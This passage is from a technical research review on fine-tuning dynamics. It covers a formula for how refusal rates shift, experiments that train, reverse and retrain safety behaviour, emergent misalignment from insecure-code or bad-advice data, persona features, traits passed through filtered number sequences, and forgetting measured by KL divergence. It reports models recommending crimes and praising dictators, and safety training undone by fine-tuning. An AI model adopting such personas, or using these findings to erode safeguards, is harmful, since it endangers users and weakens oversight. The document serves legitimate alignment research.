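The derivation is simplest for an answer of one token. Let p_in be the model's distribution over the tokens in the set, rescaled to add up to one, and p_out the same for all other tokens. If a training step changes the logits by Δz, then to first order

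ΔB ≈ B(1 − B) [Σ p_in(v) Δz(v) − Σ p_out(v) Δz(v)]

The bracket is the average logit change inside the set minus the average outside it. In the free-logit model, Δz(v) = η(q(v) − p(v)), where q is the distribution of answers in the training data. Substituting this gives

ΔB ≈ η B(1 − B) [driving term + rebound term]

Driving term = Σ (p_in(v) − p_out(v)) q(v)

Rebound term = −B Σ p_in(v)² + (1 − B) Σ p_out(v)²

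The driving term is positive if the training answers look more like the model's own refusals than like its other answers. The rebound term depends only on the model's current distribution.

Suppose two models both refuse with probability 0.80. When they refuse, one nearly always uses the same word, while the other uses two words equally often. Each model then takes a training step on the answer "Sure".

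| | One main refusal | Two equal refusals |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| "Unfortunately" | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| "Sure" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Here" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Driving term | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Rebound term | −0.556 | −0.30 |
| Change in refusal probability | −0.169η | −0.128η |

The first model loses its refusals about a third faster, although both started with the same refusal rate and trained on the same answer.

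The formula for the rebound term does not include the pretrained model, so despite its name the term is not a pull back towards that model. It is zero when B Σ p_in² equals (1 − B) Σ p_out², which happens at a refusal rate of 38% for the first model's word proportions and 50% for the second's. The term acts only when the model is trained on data, and if the data match the model's current distribution, the driving term cancels it exactly.

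For longer answers, the formula sums contributions from every position. Each contribution is weighted by the probability that the model reaches that position and by the kernel between that position and each training position. Early tokens usually matter most, because once the model has begun a refusal, B(1 − B) is close to zero and later tokens have little effect on the refusal rate.

### What the formula predicts

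The factor B(1 − B) is 0.25 when the model refuses half the time and about 0.01 when it refuses 99% of the time. The same logit changes therefore shift an uncertain behaviour much more than a settled one.

Huang and colleagues also argue that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models are both easier to reverse. This is true of the log-odds of refusing, log(B/(1 − B)), which change by η times the bracket alone, but not always of the refusal rate B. If p_in and p_out are equally concentrated, the rebound term contributes most to the change in B at a refusal rate of about 79%, and its contribution vanishes as the rate approaches 100%.

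A second prediction is that narrow training data make a behaviour easier to reverse, as in the table. The sum Σ p_in² is 1 if the model has a single refusal and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ones. However, narrow data also strengthen the driving term during the original training. If the model's only refusal is "Sorry" and every training response is "Sorry", the two terms sum to (1 − B)(1 + Σ p_out²), which is never negative. In the free-logit model, narrow data therefore don't stop the refusal rate from approaching 100%.

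The third prediction is that a model relearns a behaviour faster than it first learned it, which Huang and colleagues call the rehearsal priming effect. Later training can return B to its original value without doing the same for p_in. Suppose two models both refuse 20% of the time and divide their other answers equally between "Sure" and "Here". The first divides its refusals equally between "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". The second was trained earlier on "Sorry" and still uses it for 90% of its refusals. A training step on "Sorry" raises the refusal rate by 0.128η in the first model and 0.182η in the second.

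To apply these predictions to whole training runs, Huang and colleagues adopt Ren and Sutherland's assumption of a relatively stable kernel.

### Training a behaviour, reversing it and training it again

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. They began with pretrained models and briefly trained them on ordinary instruction data, so that earlier safety training wouldn't affect the results. They then trained a behaviour in the first stage, trained its opposite in the second and repeated the first stage in the third. They used up to 8,192 examples per stage and ran everything with three random seeds.

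| Setting | First and third stages | Second stage | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe answers written by Qwen3-8B | Unsafe answers | Share of safe answers to 1,000 prompts |
| Emergent misalignment | Incorrect or harmful advice | Correct advice | Share of misaligned answers to 44 prompts |
| Sentiment | Positive film reviews, or negative ones | The opposite reviews | Share of generated reviews that are positive |

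They left Qwen3-8B-Base out of the safety test because its released version already included some safety training.

In the second stage, the models quickly returned to their starting rates, regardless of how long the first stage lasted. The reversal worked in both directions, so misaligned models lost their misalignment within a few steps of training on good advice. This result fits the theory but doesn't isolate the rebound term, because the second stage also trained the models directly on the opposite behaviour.

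A further experiment on Llama and Gemma varied the narrowness of the safety data. The four datasets contained one fixed refusal sentence, ten refusal sentences, Qwen3-8B's own safe answers, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on narrower data reached lower safety rates. In a second stage of training on unsafe answers, they also lost safety faster when compared from the same safety rate. The order was the same when the second stage used ordinary instructions instead. The formula predicts the faster loss, but the lower initial rates don't follow from the rebound term alone, since narrow data also strengthen the driving term. The datasets also differ in more than diversity, because a fixed refusal is shorter than a full safe answer and contains less information about the request.

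To test relearning, Huang and colleagues started the third stage from checkpoints whose rates were within half a percentage point of the original rates, or within three points for misalignment. Longer training in the first stage led to faster learning in the third in every setting and model they tested.

They also checked whether the matched checkpoints still differed from the original model. The table gives the log-probability per token that Gemma-2-2B assigned to the first-stage data, averaged here over the three seeds.

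| First-stage data | Original model | After 128 first-stage steps and reversal | After 1,024 first-stage steps and reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.044 |
| Misaligned answers | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.143 |
| Positive reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.863 |
| Negative reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.902 |

The typical per-token probability of safe answers rose from about 25% to 35%, even though the reversed model was no safer than the original. Testing only the models' behaviour would not have revealed this difference.

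The original model is an imperfect baseline because it went through neither stage. Training on negative reviews can also make positive reviews more likely, because both are film reviews. A model trained only on the second-stage data would show how much of the difference comes from the first stage. The same control would help explain the faster relearning, which may be partly due to familiarity with the format. Huang and colleagues describe their experiments as consistent with the theory, since measuring the two terms directly in a large model would take too much computation.

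### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it recommended crimes and praised dictators. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers in their experiment was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a preregistered set of 48.

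The most informative control used the same kind of vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so learning to write insecure code can't explain the effect on its own.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. In each area, it compared fine-tuning on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, the subtly wrong ones slightly more so, while correct answers did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

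Later experiments produced very different rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on three kinds of bad advice. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) used training data that expressed harmless but unusual preferences.

| Training data | Questions | Misaligned answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 168 | 26.8% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
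| Risky financial advice | 168 | 34.5% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Advice on extreme sports | 168 | 27.3% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Insecure code | 8 | 1.8–5.2% | Nadaf |
| Insecure code for a security course | 8 | 4.5–8.0% | Nadaf |
| Unusual aesthetic preferences | 8 | 5.9% | *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* |
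| Scatological preferences | 8 | 4.5% | *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* |

The rates depend on the questions, the judge and the model, so only rows from the same source are comparable. The last four rows make low rates hard to interpret. Nadaf's runs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did not reproduce the security-course control, and harmless preferences produced about as many misaligned answers as insecure code did. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that malicious training content caused the change. The rates of about 30% after bad advice are much stronger evidence, especially alongside Wang and colleagues' correct-answer controls.

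### Why bad advice in one area might affect all answers

In kernel terms, emergent misalignment requires a link between the training prompts and unrelated questions. Nadaf measured this link at the first step of fine-tuning by taking the inner product of the training update with the gradient of a margin. The margin is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. The update used only the sign of each parameter's gradient, as in the approximation to early Adam training.

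In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the first training step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers more than the first step on the same code framed as educational. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two steps shared, and a step on harmless chat data was more strongly linked than either code step to the margin between misaligned and aligned answers. The first-step measure also predicted how far each group's margin would move over 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. It mostly showed which questions any fine-tuning would move the margin on, rather than which datasets cause misalignment.

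Wang and colleagues propose that the link is a persona. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss by making bad advice about cars more likely, but it also changes answers on other subjects. They looked for these characters with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into many separate features. One feature, which was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, rose in every misaligned model. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's internal vectors made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

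In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf instead removed a group of persona directions from the model's internal vectors throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to none, while removing random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the directions carry only the broad misalignment.

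Training a model on bad advice in one area can strengthen a general character instead of teaching it to give bad advice in that area only. Soligo and colleagues, cited in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), found that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. The two-prompt kernel example suggests that this is because a change shared by many linked prompts has a larger eigenvalue than one that separates them. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but none produced a clearly less misaligned solution at a similar training loss. In most cases, misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

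Forgetting may also contribute, because a model whose earlier safety training is weakened by fine-tuning could return to habits from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found only modest support for this. On their two larger question sets, the safety scores of the pretrained and misaligned models had an average correlation of about 0.3, and their typical scores usually differed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that the model may instead become worse at keeping different characters apart. It proposes testing this by training on harmful data while preserving the model's answers when it plays various characters. If the model still becomes misaligned, losing the ability to keep characters apart can't be the only cause.

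Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when the training data contains no visibly harmful content. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned.

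The broad behaviour is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. This reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%, but the model was then more likely to write insecure code than after training on secure code. Given Huang and colleagues' results on relearning, a low score after this further training doesn't mean the model has returned to its original state.

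### Forgetting and distance from the original model

Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities unrelated to the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim that how much a model forgets depends on how far its answers on the new task have moved from the original model's. They measure this distance by KL(p₀‖p), averaged over prompts from the new task, where p₀ is the original model's distribution and p is the fine-tuned model's. A developer can compute this distance without knowing which old abilities to test.

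Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than SFT. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

For a more controlled test, the researchers pretrained a small network on images of digits and clothes, then fine-tuned it to give any even label to an even digit and any odd label to an odd one. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothes. The table shows how well different measures of change in the network predicted forgetting.

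| Measure | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the output distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in the weights (best of three measures) | 0.58 |
| Change in the activations (best of two measures) | 0.55 |

Suppose the original network gives an image of a 4 a probability of 0.4 for "4", 0.1 for "8" and 0.5 for odd labels. Reinforcement learning can raise the probabilities of "4" and "8" to 0.8 and 0.2, which preserves their proportions. In the notation above, it raises B and leaves p_in unchanged. SFT with the label "8" is just as correct for this task, but it reverses the model's preference between the two even labels. The KL divergence from the new distribution to the original is 0.69 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after SFT.

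Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the correct solution with the smallest divergence of this kind. The best predictor in the table measures the divergence in the opposite direction, so the theorem and the measurements don't match exactly.

The loss function itself doesn't seem to cause the forgetting. SFT on labels computed to keep the divergence as small as possible caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. Training on the model's own current answers reduced forgetting, while penalising wrong answers made little difference.

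Other experiments give less support to a single law relating KL divergence to forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. Each estimate used 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning moved further in KL divergence than the SFT model but kept more of its earlier ability.

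*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) attributes forgetting to the larger parameter changes that SFT makes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that weight changes predicted forgetting poorly, though the figures in the table come from their small network.

The choice of teacher also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, whose own answers were probably more like the teacher's. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training task, the Qwen model did better after SFT than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

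The one-step formula may explain the mixed results. The effect on an old task depends on the kernel between the old and new tasks, which the KL divergence on the new task doesn't measure. When researchers compare training methods on the same model and task, the kernel may be similar in every run, so the divergence can predict forgetting well. Across different models and tasks, the same divergence could correspond to very different amounts of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism for the relationship between divergence and forgetting and don't know whether it holds for the largest models.
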